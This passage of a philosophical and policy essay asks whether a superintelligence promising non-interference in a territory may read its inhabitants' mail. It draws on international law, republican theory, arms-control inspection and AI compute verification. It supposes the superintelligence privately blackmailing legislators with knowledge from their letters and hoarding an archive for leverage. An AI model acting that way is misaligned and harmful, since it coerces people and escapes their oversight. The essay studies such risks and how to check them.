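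By this test, the superintelligence does not intervene by reading the mail, even if the lecturer were to give up his course, because nobody was trying to force him to. The threat to stop the engineer's project is coercive, but parliament accepted that threat when it signed the agreement. Using the information later could also be coercive, for example if the superintelligence learned from the mail that a shipyard was running out of cash and threatened to ruin it unless parliament changed a law.

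States also have a right to control who enters their territory, and entry can violate that right without coercion. The same judges found that American flights over Nicaragua had violated its sovereignty. The German judges drew a similar distinction between entering a home and asking about it. A superintelligence that flew drones over the territory without permission would violate this right even if the drones only took photographs. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who copies data from abroad also violates it. In the running example, parliament has given permission, so the question doesn't arise.

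The law between states may not be a good model here. States tolerate spying partly because they all do it and can all defend themselves against it, using codes, spies of their own and the power to expel foreign diplomats they catch. The people of the territory can't read the superintelligence's thoughts or keep secrets from it, so watching them may be much harder to justify than spying between rough equals.

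### A reader nobody discovers

Stanley Benn argued in 1971 that secretly watching people can wrong them even if they never find out, because it falsifies their understanding of their own situation. In the divorce the superintelligence reads about, the wife writes to her sister and chooses her words for that one reader. If someone else is secretly reading, she is also confiding in a stranger, which she never chose to do. The secret reader doesn't change a word of the letter, but makes her wrong about what she is doing when she writes it.

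Tony Doyle tested this argument in 2009 on what he called perfect voyeurism, in which the watcher is never discovered and never tells anyone what he has seen. Doyle concluded that such a watcher does nothing wrong, although voyeurs who are caught can do grave harm. Tegmark's protector god would be a perfect voyeur if it stopped making its small corrections.

Benn's argument doesn't depend on the woman finding out, since her belief was already false when she wrote. But people are often wrong about their circumstances without anyone having wronged them, as she may be about whether her sister keeps the letter. So the argument needs more than her mistake, and the best candidate is the reader's attitude to it. He knows, or could easily guess, that she would object, and he relies on her ignorance to get what he wants. Even if he leaves her life exactly as it was, he treats her wishes about it as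 if they didn't count.

This seems right about most voyeurs. But it makes the wrong depend on what the watched person would want, so it covers only people who would object. Some of the ten million might be happy for a superintelligence to read their mail. The wrong it describes is also a form of disrespect, and people can be disrespectful without interfering. Someone who silently despises his neighbours has treated them badly in a way, but he has not changed anything in their lives.

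A more practical objection to real voyeurs is that they can't be sure of staying hidden, so they risk other people's peace of mind. This objection is weaker against a superintelligence, which might be surer of staying hidden than any human could be. But it would also have to keep what it learned from affecting its decisions outside the territory.

In the running example nobody is deceived, because the agreement discloses the reading. Benn's objection to secret watching would apply only if the superintelligence went beyond what it had disclosed. He also objected to open watching that people don't want, but in that case they at least know they are being watched.

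Disclosure may work less well after twenty years. In the camera studies, some participants said they had forgotten about the camera. Suppose the people of the territory behave as they always did because they have stopped thinking about the superintelligence. The woman would mention the agreement if asked, but she again writes to her sister with only one reader in mind. The superintelligence has not deceived her, so it is not to blame in the way a voyeur is. But her unchanged letters are no longer evidence that she accepts the second reader, because she may simply have forgotten about it. A reminder might make her tear a letter up.

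### A power nobody uses

Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, holds that people are unfree if they can act as they like only because someone more powerful allows it. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this view to superintelligence and quotes Pettit's definition of domination, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can choose it without regard to the interests or opinions of the people affected. A democratic law also interferes with people, but it need not dominate them, because they can challenge it and remove the government that passed it.

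Sparrow argues that even a superintelligence that cared about people would make them its pets. A dog may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as its owner likes. He thinks the same would be true if a friendly superintelligence asked people what they wanted and then carried it out. His reason is that a government that listens is compatible with freedom only because citizens who aren't convinced can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

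Sparrow thinks that even a superintelligence guaranteed never to want to harm anyone would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. In his view, people would be free only if the machine were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build that inability into a superintelligence.

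A non-interference guarantee adds a promise not to use the superintelligence's power but leaves that power intact. On Sparrow's view, the ten million people are therefore unfree even if the superintelligence always keeps its promise. Watching plays almost no part in this argument. The superintelligence could seize the territory whether or not it had read any letters, so if power alone is the problem, the people would be just as dominated if it stopped reading. Sparrow concludes that humanity should reconsider building such machines at all. But the argument doesn't help people who already live beside one decide which terms to ask for, because it applies equally to every possible arrangement.

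The best republican reply is that knowledge adds to power. Andrew Roberts argued in 2015 that when people lose their privacy, others can gain new power over them. Pettit's definition allows for this because it makes domination a matter of degree.

Suppose the territory's parliament votes 102 to 99 against giving the superintelligence more land. Two changed votes would reverse the result. A superintelligence that has read everyone's letters knows which members have hidden debts or affairs, and could threaten two of them in private. The public would see an ordinary vote. Without the letters, the superintelligence might have to threaten the whole country openly, and people would at least know that it had broken its promise. Reading the letters gives it a way to interfere that people are less able to challenge, because they may never learn of it.

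The reply is stronger against a human government than against a superintelligence. A police force that has no file on a politician may need months to compile one, so already having the file makes a difference to what it can do. A superintelligence that could read the politician's letters in a second on the day of the vote would gain little by reading them earlier.

If people delete their messages and street cameras record over their old footage, a superintelligence that has kept no copies can't find out next year what a member of parliament did last spring. But one that has kept everything can search the records of her whole life for something to use against her. Keeping the archive therefore adds much more to its power than reading does. A republican who accepted that some superintelligence would always be nearby would still have good reason to object to the archive.

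Pettit's informal "eyeball test" for domination is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence because they would have a strong incentive to please it, as pets please their owners. In the case considered here, however, nobody flatters the superintelligence or worries about it, so the people pass the test even though they are dominated by Pettit's definition. The test assumes that people generally have an accurate sense of where they stand, so a republican could say that these people have misjudged their position. Their conduct would then not be evidence for or against their freedom, and the argument would rest entirely on what the superintelligence is able to do.

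On the rival view, negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody prevents them from doing what they want. A superintelligence that watches without changing anything doesn't prevent them. Sparrow thinks that people who write about friendly AI are too attached to this idea, and suspects that it suits those whose funders are already very powerful. Whatever their motives, negative liberty fits the ordinary meaning of "interfere" better than republicanism does. Pettit defines domination by the capacity to interfere, which would make no sense if having that capacity already counted as interfering.

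### What the promise covers

The answers differ most clearly when we apply the same tests to three versions of the superintelligence, none of which changes anything in the territory.

| Test | It reads openly and nobody minds | It reads secretly and nobody finds out | It could read but never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion, as in *Nicaragua* | Not intervention | Not intervention | Not intervention |
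| A menace of surveillance, as the European Court of Human Rights found in *Klass* | Interference, which may be justified | Interference, which may be justified | Interference, if the law allows secret reading |
| Keeping private data, as the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled | Interference, which may be justified | Interference, which may be justified | No interference until it keeps something |
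| Deception, as Benn argued | No deception | A wrong | No deception |
| Uncontrolled power, as Sparrow argues | Domination, greater if it keeps an archive | Domination, greater if it keeps an archive | Domination |

In the running example, the superintelligence promised not to alter what happens in the territory. If the words have their usual meaning, it keeps that promise when it reads without altering anything. The European courts can use "interference" more broadly because a government that interferes with privacy can still show that it was justified. The guarantee includes no exception for justified interference. Under the European definition, the superintelligence would therefore have broken the guarantee on the first day, by carrying out the inspection that the same agreement provides for.

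People who object to the reading could accept all this and still want different terms. The woman writing to her sister may not want a second reader, whether or not the reading counts as interference. The superintelligence can't answer her objection by showing that it has kept a promise not to interfere.

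## How existing inspection regimes limit what the inspector sees

A factory that complies fully with an arms treaty can still contain things its owners don't want foreign inspectors to see. Negotiators have therefore spent decades deciding where inspectors may go, what they may measure and what they may take home. Most of these rules protect lawful secrets but also make violations a little easier to hide.

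### Counting nuclear material

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise. Paragraph 4 of its model agreement from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, requires inspections to avoid "undue interference" in a country's peaceful nuclear activities, especially in the running of its plants. The word "undue" implies that an inspector who holds up work to weigh a container is interfering, but that the agreement allows this if she does it no more than necessary. Iran's agreement with the IAEA repeats the clause with the country's name filled in.

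Other paragraphs make the rule more specific. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must protect industrial secrets. Inspectors can study particularly sensitive designs on the country's own premises, so that no copy has to leave. They concentrate on the stages where material could most easily go into a weapon. Their main method is accounting, which doesn't require reading physicists' letters. They compare the uranium or plutonium that should be in a plant with what they can measure, then report how much is missing and how accurate that figure is.

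Nuclear material accounting has limits even in a plant that hides nothing. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1 per cent, their margin of error is 80 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

Undeclared work is a bigger problem. The agency used to limit its intrusion by looking mainly where countries told it to look. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear site near Baghdad, and found the declared material where it should have been. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site, and the agency learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then widened its search in 1997 by adopting an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to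 take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret work.

### Covering up what is irrelevant

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member that suspects another of cheating to request a challenge inspection at any site it names. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the host openly withhold some things from inspectors. Under *managed access*, the host's staff can remove sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment. They can insist that chemical tests show only whether substances on the treaty's lists are present. They can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.

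In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift a corner of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they think acceptable. They may not look for or write down clearly irrelevant information, or keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

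Inspectors who choose buildings at random can miss forbidden work, and they are much more likely to miss a small programme than a large one. If they enter ten of 50 buildings and only one contains the work, they have a 20 per cent chance of entering that building. If the work occupies five buildings, their chance of entering at least one of them rises to about 69 per cent.

Restricting the chemical tests creates a different problem, because a laboratory that looks only for listed substances will miss a new one. Members did not add the Novichok nerve agents to the lists until 2019, the year after somebody used one in Salisbury, England. Delay also helps a violator, because the host may have around five days between learning which site the inspectors want to see and letting them in. Inspectors can monitor the exits and check goods vehicles during part of that time, but they are not allowed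 to search people leaving or their private cars.

It is still uncertain how well managed access would work against a determined cheat. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so experience with it comes mainly from practice exercises.

### Blurred pictures that everybody can have

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military activity. Their route can take in any point in the country, but the treaty limits how much detail they can record. Ordinary and video cameras may have a resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that blur into one. The limit is 50 centimetres for infrared sensors and three metres for radar. Crews may not intercept radio signals, and they may not circle over a target or cross their own path unless the host agrees.

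The host can check most of this itself. Its technicians inspect the sensors before the flight, and its monitors travel on the plane. Covers block the sensors on the way to and from the observation flight, and crews can remove them only from outside the aircraft. The host gets a copy of the pictures, and every other member can get one too. This helps countries without satellites, and it means that nobody has to accept the observer's description of what the pictures show.

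These rules protect the finer details of military bases and prevent an observer from hovering over one of them. They also give a violator time to hide equipment. The host learns of a visit at least 72 hours before the crew arrives and normally sees the route at least 24 hours before the flight, which is long enough to drive a missile launcher into a shed. New cameras can't easily make up for this, because members must approve them by consensus, as the Congressional Research Service (2016) explains.

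The Open Skies Treaty's cap on image resolution protects less than it used to. Companies sell satellite pictures with a resolution of 25 centimetres, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. When the United States announced in 2020 that it was leaving the treaty, its officials argued that satellites could supply the pictures quickly at less cost, according to TRT World's *US says it's pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty*. They also accused Russia of breaking the treaty by restricting flights. India Today NE's *United States formally withdraws from open skies treaty that supported Russian Security* reports that both countries had put some areas off limits, including Kaliningrad and Hawaii.

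After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, Russia demanded guarantees that the remaining members would not pass their pictures of Russian territory to Washington. Such guarantees are hard to check once the pictures exist. In June 2021, President Vladimir Putin signed a law to withdraw from the treaty (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*).

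The other members have kept flying. In 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry announced a flight by Canada and Germany for the week of 31 August (Mondo, *Njemački „erbas“ od ponedjeljka nad BiH*) and one led by Romania for the following week (RTV Slon, *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH*). Both times the ministry told citizens that the flight was planned and that they had no reason to be alarmed. It evidently thought some people might be alarmed, even though the cameras were there to photograph military activity.

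### Treaties that protect the watcher

The United States and the Soviet Union took almost the opposite approach to satellites. In their 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences, each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, which mainly meant spy satellites, and not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. Under these agreements, the watched country is the one that might interfere, by blinding a satellite or hiding a missile from it.

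The clauses protect verification and do not limit what the satellites may photograph. They do preserve some privacy, because neither country had to change its existing construction practices. Workers who had always assembled submarines under a roof could continue to do so. This left verification incomplete, because satellites could count missile silos fairly well but could not see how many warheads were inside a missile. Later treaties therefore added inspections on the ground.

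A ban on concealment can restrict much ordinary conduct. The two countries' next agreement, signed in 1979 but never ratified, forbade them to encrypt the signals from missile tests when that would impede verification. If the territory's agreement had a similar clause, the woman who writes to her sister about her divorce might violate it by writing in code.

The satellite clauses show that states can accept being watched from above as legitimate. But the arrangement was reciprocal, since both superpowers had satellites and each could threaten the other's.

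### A box that answers yes or no

A measurement good enough to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead could also reveal to inspectors how to build one. The usual solution is an *information barrier*, a machine that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows inspectors only a green or red light.

The light protects the design only if both sides trust the machine. The host worries that the inspector has hidden a recorder in it, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues report in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) that trustworthy barriers have been difficult to build.

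In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding the sensitive measurement altogether. They borrowed from cryptography the *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. In their simplest example, Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks them. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob can't work out what it was.

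Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, developed the idea for warheads. In the version that Philippe and colleagues describe, a beam of neutrons passes through an object and makes bubbles in detectors behind it. The inspection goes like this, with invented numbers:

1. The two sides agree on the number of bubbles a detector would show with nothing in front of it, say 1,000.
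2. In private, and for every angle the inspector might choose, the host works out what each detector would record behind a genuine warhead and loads the detector with the remainder. A spot that would record 600 bubbles starts with 400.
3. The inspector chooses an angle. One of the objects is a reference warhead that she already trusts, perhaps because she picked it from a missile in service.
4. The host presents the sets of detectors loaded for that angle, one for each object, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which object.
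5. Both sides monitor the beam to make sure that every object receives the agreed dose, and then they count the bubbles.

Every detector behind a genuine warhead ends at a count of about 1,000, with random variation of about 32. The inspector knew beforehand to expect this if the host was honest, and she could have generated similar numbers without inspecting the warhead, so she learns nothing about its design from the result.

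Suppose the host presents a fake that lets more neutrons through, so the same spot records 750. With the honest load of 400, the total is 1,150, which exceeds the expected 1,000 by nearly five times the usual variation. The host could prepare a special load of 250 to suit the fake, but the inspector may put the detectors with that load behind the reference warhead, where the total would be only 850. With two objects, the host has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round and about a 3 per cent chance over five rounds, if the test catches every mismatch.

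Real tests would miss some. If there are n objects and the test misses a mismatch with probability β, Philippe and colleagues calculate that a cheat's chance of escaping one round is at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and a β of 0.1, that comes to 19 per cent, and repeating the test lowers it. They tried the method on five patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood, one matching the reference pattern and four altered. They could confirm the match without learning the pattern's layout, and detect significant differences. The experiment tested the principle with seven detectors at one angle, and did not use a warhead.

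The method proves only that the objects are alike, as Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. If the reference is an empty container, a row of empty containers will pass. Inspectors therefore need a reference they can trust and have to keep track of it between visits. Each measurement could take tens of minutes or hours, so they can't repeat it hundreds of times as a computer would.

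A failed test also reveals information. If the host positions a genuine warhead slightly wrong, the edges of its parts show up in the count. If the neutron beam never came on, the detectors would show the host's entire secret load. The risk of exposure discourages cheating, but it also means a technician's mistake could reveal an honest host's secret.

### The drug dog

American police also use a detector that answers yes or no, the drug-detection dog. While an Illinois state trooper wrote Roy Caballes a warning for speeding, a colleague walked a dog around the car. The dog reacted at the boot, where the officers found marijuana. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled six to two that the sniff did not violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding contraband, and that a well-trained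 dog reveals nothing else. He contrasted the sniff with pointing a thermal camera at a house, which the Court had treated as a search four years earlier because the camera could also reveal lawful activities, such as someone taking a bath.

The rule protects anything lawful that a driver has in the boot. It also limits detection, since a dog trained to find drugs won't notice a stolen painting.

Justice David Souter objected that real dogs make mistakes. An officer who trusts a mistaken dog opens the boot and sees everything in it, so the driver loses the privacy that the yes-or-no answer was supposed to protect. An honest host whose warhead fails the neutron test is in much the same position. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected separately that bringing a dog to a routine traffic stop makes the stop more hostile and frightening. A driver with nothing to hide may learn to dread the dog even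 if it is never wrong, so limiting what a detector reveals doesn't determine how people will feel about its use.

The Court later limited where police could use a narrow detector. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it ruled that taking a drug dog onto the porch of a house was a search, because the officers had physically gone there to gather evidence without permission.

### What the watched party has to be able to do

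Drivers can't inspect the police in return, but they can challenge them in court. States that accept inspection usually have stronger protections. Many of these depend on the state being able to understand, refuse or retaliate against the inspector.

| Protection | What it demands of the watched party |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of observation flights, under Open Skies | Aircraft or partners, and a way to see into the other party |
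| Checking the sensors before a flight, under Open Skies | Enough expertise to spot a hidden capability |
| Rejecting particular inspectors, under IAEA agreements | More than one possible inspector |
| Covering equipment, under the chemical weapons rules | A cover that the inspector can't see through or reason around |
| Loading detectors in private, in the zero-knowledge method | The ability to keep a secret from the inspector |
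| Leaving the treaty | The strength to cope with what the other party does next |

The states in an inspection regime don't have to be equally powerful. Bosnia is much weaker than Germany but can still put its own monitors on a German plane, and it can call on other members if there is a dispute. The gap between a superintelligence and the people it watched would be far larger than the gap between any two of these states.

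Some inspection rules can still work when the inspector is much more powerful than the people she inspects, because only she has to follow them. She can choose the least intrusive method or throw away irrelevant notes even if those people are helpless, but they would have to trust that she had done so.

### Watching people who have made no agreement

The closest human case is the monitoring of isolated peoples in the Amazon. Brazil's agency for indigenous peoples, FUNAI, used to send teams to attract these groups with gifts. Many people died after contact, often of infections such as influenza and measles, to which they had little immunity. In 1987 the agency changed its policy to normally leave isolated groups alone unless they sought contact or faced a grave emergency, and to try to keep everyone else off their land.

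FUNAI still has to know roughly where the groups are so that it can draw boundaries and notice when loggers are getting close. Its staff have looked for footprints, abandoned shelters and gardens, and have flown over villages. They watch mainly to protect people from outsiders, whereas the superintelligence watches to enforce a promise. Still, a much more powerful society has decided to let a smaller one govern itself while continuing to observe it.

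In *Remote sensing and conservation of isolated indigenous villages in Amazonia* (2014), Robert Walker, Marcus Hamilton and Aaron Groth argued for using satellites more to monitor such villages. They studied five villages near the border between Brazil and Peru, measuring the houses, gardens and cleared land in satellite images. They considered this safer, cheaper and less invasive than flying over a village or meeting its inhabitants. But satellite images can't show who is ill indoors, and they may miss people who move about beneath the trees. Flights, which the satellites were meant to replace, had also already confirmed where the five villages were.

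Low flights disturb people, at least briefly. In photographs that FUNAI released in 2008 from a flight over the Brazilian state of Acre, people painted red and black aim bows at the plane. In 2016 a photographer in a helicopter over the same state photographed people shooting arrows at it. Such photographs cover only a few minutes, so they can't show whether anyone later moved house or avoided a garden. The people may also have feared an attack rather than minded being watched. Even so, the crews interrupted whatever the village had been doing just by flying past.

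Satellites avoid that disturbance because nobody in the village knows about them. The villagers have therefore never agreed to be photographed, and FUNAI can't ask them without making the contact its policy is meant to prevent. The people in the territory, by contrast, at least had a parliament that could read the agreement before signing it.

Knowing more about a protected group can also make it harder to leave alone. In 2015 Walker and the anthropologist Kim Hill argued in the journal *Science* that small isolated groups were unlikely to survive in the long run, and that governments should plan careful contact with them. Indigenous organisations and campaigners objected strongly, partly because of the harm earlier contacts had done. The villagers took no part in the debate and had no way of knowing about it.

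## Should a non-interference guarantee limit observation?

People who object to the superintelligence's reading could ask for a limit on observation, but someone could then build a rival wherever it had agreed not to look.

### The case against limits

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. One may be a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. In one of Bostrom's hypothetical examples, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries.

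Punishment wouldn't be enough to prevent mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause it whatever the penalty, which would mean more than ten people in a territory of ten million. Even halving their number might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 per cent, since one such person could be enough to cause the destruction. Governments would therefore have to watch everyone closely enough to stop attacks while people were still preparing them.

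Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or dispatch the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines check the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, supplying the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its economic output. At that rate, tags for the territory would cost $1.4 billion a year.

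He adds that a country that refused such safeguards, perhaps because it valued privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it otherwise governed itself well. A territory with strict observation limits could be in the same position. Outsiders could fairly ask why they should bear the risk that its privacy creates.

The economist Robin Hanson replies in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that extreme cases make bad rules. Another reply, Brewer's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is less reassuring in the territory, because the engineer may cause one by accident if she expects her machine to cure diseases and is wrong about what it will do.

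Bostrom doesn't say whether surveillance through the freedom tag, a wearable device with cameras and microphones, would be good on balance. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. It gives a superintelligence no reason to read about a couple's divorce, unless reading everyone's mail is the only way to detect such acts.

Limits on observation could also hide cruelty. Suppose the head of a remote boarding school beats the children and destroys their letters home. A superintelligence that saw everything would know, but this would not help the children, because under the guarantee in the running example it rescues nobody. They would need an exception that let it act or at least tell someone. The objection is therefore serious, but it applies mainly to non-interference rather than to limits on observation. An exception for abuse would also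 give the superintelligence more offences to look for, and people more reason to fear its mistakes. The territory could instead guarantee everyone a way to call for outside help, though a child in a locked room might not be able to reach it.

Opponents of limits can add that the harm from watching seems small. The Snowden disclosures probably reduced reading of sensitive Wikipedia articles by only a few per cent, and people on camera often report getting used to it. Compared with the danger of a rival superintelligence, the loss of a few evening courses may seem trivial.

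### The case for limits

The lecturer's course stays cancelled even if people get used to being watched. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, treats getting used to surveillance as a harm in itself, because many small intrusions gradually condition a society to accept it. If people in the territory stopped noticing that the superintelligence read their letters, parliament might more readily accept microphones in people's kitchens. Someone defending the letter-reading could answer that people also get used to harmless things. If people's discomfort fades, that alone doesn't show whether they have adjusted to something harmless or lowered their standards.

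Bostrom shares some of these concerns. He expects that people who believe everything they do is on the record might become more guarded and conventional. He also warns that a surveillance system built for good purposes creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use it that way. In the territory, this danger comes mainly from the archive, because even if the superintelligence is trustworthy today, its successor or someone who stole a copy could search decades of private letters.

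His reply is that a careful system, built in calm times, might prevent a much harsher one built in a panic. The same reasoning can support limits on observation. Accepting a modest inspection now could save people from a blockade or an invasion after the first scare.

Whether to limit one kind of observation depends largely on how much it adds to the others. Suppose somebody tries to build a rival superintelligence twice a century. Monitoring electricity meters and chip counts catches 95% of attempts, and reading everyone's letters as well raises this to 99%. On average, 0.1 rivals a century would then go undetected without the letters and 0.02 with them. If a rival could kill everyone, that difference would outweigh a great many evening courses. But if the letters raised the rate only from 99% to 99.1%, they would prevent 0.002 missed rivals a century, and the case for reading them would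 be much weaker. Nobody knows the real figures. Even if the danger is enormous, divorce letters might reveal almost nothing about it, so the size of the danger doesn't settle the matter by itself.

### Separating the answer from the letters

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues look for ways to get useful information without exposing everything else. A system has *structured transparency* to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. A secret ballot, for example, lets the public learn the vote totals without revealing how any individual voted.

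They divide the task into five parts, which we can apply to the woman's letter to her sister. *Input privacy* lets a machine process the letter without revealing it to anyone. *Output privacy* stops anyone from working out what she wrote from the machine's answer. *Input verification* confirms that the letter is genuine, and *output verification* confirms that the machine ran the agreed check. *Flow governance* settles who can change the arrangement, for instance by requiring the consent of both parliament and the superintelligence.

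Information is hard to control because whoever receives it can copy it. Useful facts also tend to come with private ones, as when a driving licence shows a barman someone's address as well as their age. An overseer who checks for misuse learns enough to misuse the information too.

Electricity meters show how useful information can come bundled with private information. Trask and colleagues note that detailed readings can reveal even which television channel a household is watching. But a large computing project could be found with much less detail. Fifty thousand chips that draw 700 watts each need 35 megawatts, as much as 70,000 homes that average half a kilowatt. A monthly total for each street would expose a project that large without revealing what anyone watches. It would miss a project with 50 chips, which would draw only as much as 70 homes. Whether that matters depends on how much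 computing a rival would need, which better methods could reduce.

### Five limits in the territory

The simplest limit would bar the superintelligence from placing sensors in the territory or copying its mail. It could still count chips arriving by ship, read exported newspapers and photograph roofs from orbit. Without copies of private letters, neither the superintelligence nor a thief who broke into its records could later use them. But it could miss a builder who made chips at home or hid them in a mine, and it might respond to that risk by blocking all chip imports.

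People could instead run the sensors themselves and report the results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements between countries describes inspectors visiting data centres to count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends interviews and programmes for whistleblowers, who might expose a project that no meter could detect.

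The territory could be inspected without handing over its computing logs. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the party under inspection keeps its records and sends the verifier only a signed *hash* of each, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. The verifier can later choose records at random, which the inspected party must put into a secure device that reveals only what both sides agreed to disclose. If 1 per cent of the territory's logs were false, and the device recognised every false one, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one log in a million were false, the chance would be about 0.03 per cent. The checks would miss a secret computer that produced no logs, though a meter or a whistleblower might reveal it.

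Using human inspectors would keep most private information from the superintelligence, but some people might fear the inspectors more than they fear it. Participants in the experiment with the animated interviewer worried less about judgement when they thought no person was listening. Inspectors can gossip, and they may deliberately ignore the rival if parliament itself is building it.

A machine that gave only yes-or-no answers could avoid the gossip. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) describe a landlord who wants to know whether tenants have damaged a building. An AI model examines the day's camera recordings but can report only whether there is serious damage, and it keeps no memory of what it saw. In the territory, a model with the same limits could read the letters and tell the superintelligence only whether somebody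 was building a rival.

The question would have to stay fixed. A superintelligence free to choose its questions could single out one person among ten million with 24 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, because 24 answers can distinguish about 16.8 million possibilities. But with a fixed question, it might miss a new kind of rival that nobody had thought to describe, and it would ignore the children at the boarding school. As with a drug dog's mistaken alert, a false alarm could still expose an innocent person's letters.

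Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working system on related principles, using small language models inside protected hardware. When they asked questions designed to extract secrets from a private database, the unprotected models revealed them in 79 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. With the protections, the rate fell to 3 per cent or less. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers counted only secrets that their detection software had recognised. Their method for hiding which records a query uses has to go through every record each time, so they consider it impractical for more than 100,000 records. A superintelligence could presumably handle more, but the letters of ten million people might still be too many.

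Another option is to let the superintelligence read everything and then forget it. This would stop it from using an old letter under a new agreement, but it could miss a project that develops slowly. If it forgot each purchase after a month, someone who bought 100 chips a month could collect 12,000 in ten years, and the superintelligence would never know about more than 100 of them. It could keep a running total for each buyer, but the more totals it kept, the less it would forget.

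The fifth limit lets the superintelligence watch everything but forbids it to use what it learns, except to stop a rival. This reduces detection less than the other limits do, because the superintelligence can search everything it has ever seen. It should also protect the shipyard from a warning to its bank, and shoppers from grain purchases based on farmers' letters, if the superintelligence can keep what it reads out of its other decisions.

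In human societies, the cost of surveillance has helped to limit it. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* observes that police have had a reason to avoid irrelevant phone records because officers' time is expensive, and that AI could review the records cheaply. A superintelligence would have no such reason to stop reading, so a ban on using what it observed would depend almost entirely on its good faith.

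| Limit | What it prevents if the superintelligence complies | What it fails to detect | What people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensors inside | Reading and later use of private letters | Hidden work that leaves no trace outside | What they send out, but not whether tiny sensors are present |
| Sensors run by people | Most direct reading by the superintelligence | Projects that the inspectors miss or protect | Their own equipment and reports |
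| Yes-or-no answers only | Reading of letters that raise no alarm | Anything the question leaves out | The output, and perhaps simple hardware |
| Checking and then forgetting | Later use of old records | Slow projects whose early signs are gone | Almost nothing |
| Free watching with a ban on use | Harm from acting on private information | Only what full observation would also miss | Little, unless it breaks the ban carelessly |

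### What people could check

If the superintelligence promises to stop reading letters, the lecturer still has to believe it. The self-censorship model shows roughly how confident he would need to be. Suppose his course counts as 0.5 and he wrongly thinks the agreement tolerates only 0.2. With a boldness of 2 and an expected severity of 1, he returns to machine learning only if he puts the chance of secret reading below 20 per cent. If the promise reduced his suspicion from certainty to 30 per cent, he would feel somewhat safer but would still teach bridges instead of machine learning.

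The engineer can't check the promise either, so an uncheckable limit on observation could leave much of the deterrence in place, along with the chilling effect. The people most likely to take advantage of the limit would be Bostrom's undeterrable few, who would have tried anyway and would now be more likely to succeed. A superintelligence that kept the promise would lose some detection without restoring many courses of action. It would still spare people the later use of their letters, which is worth something even if they never find out.

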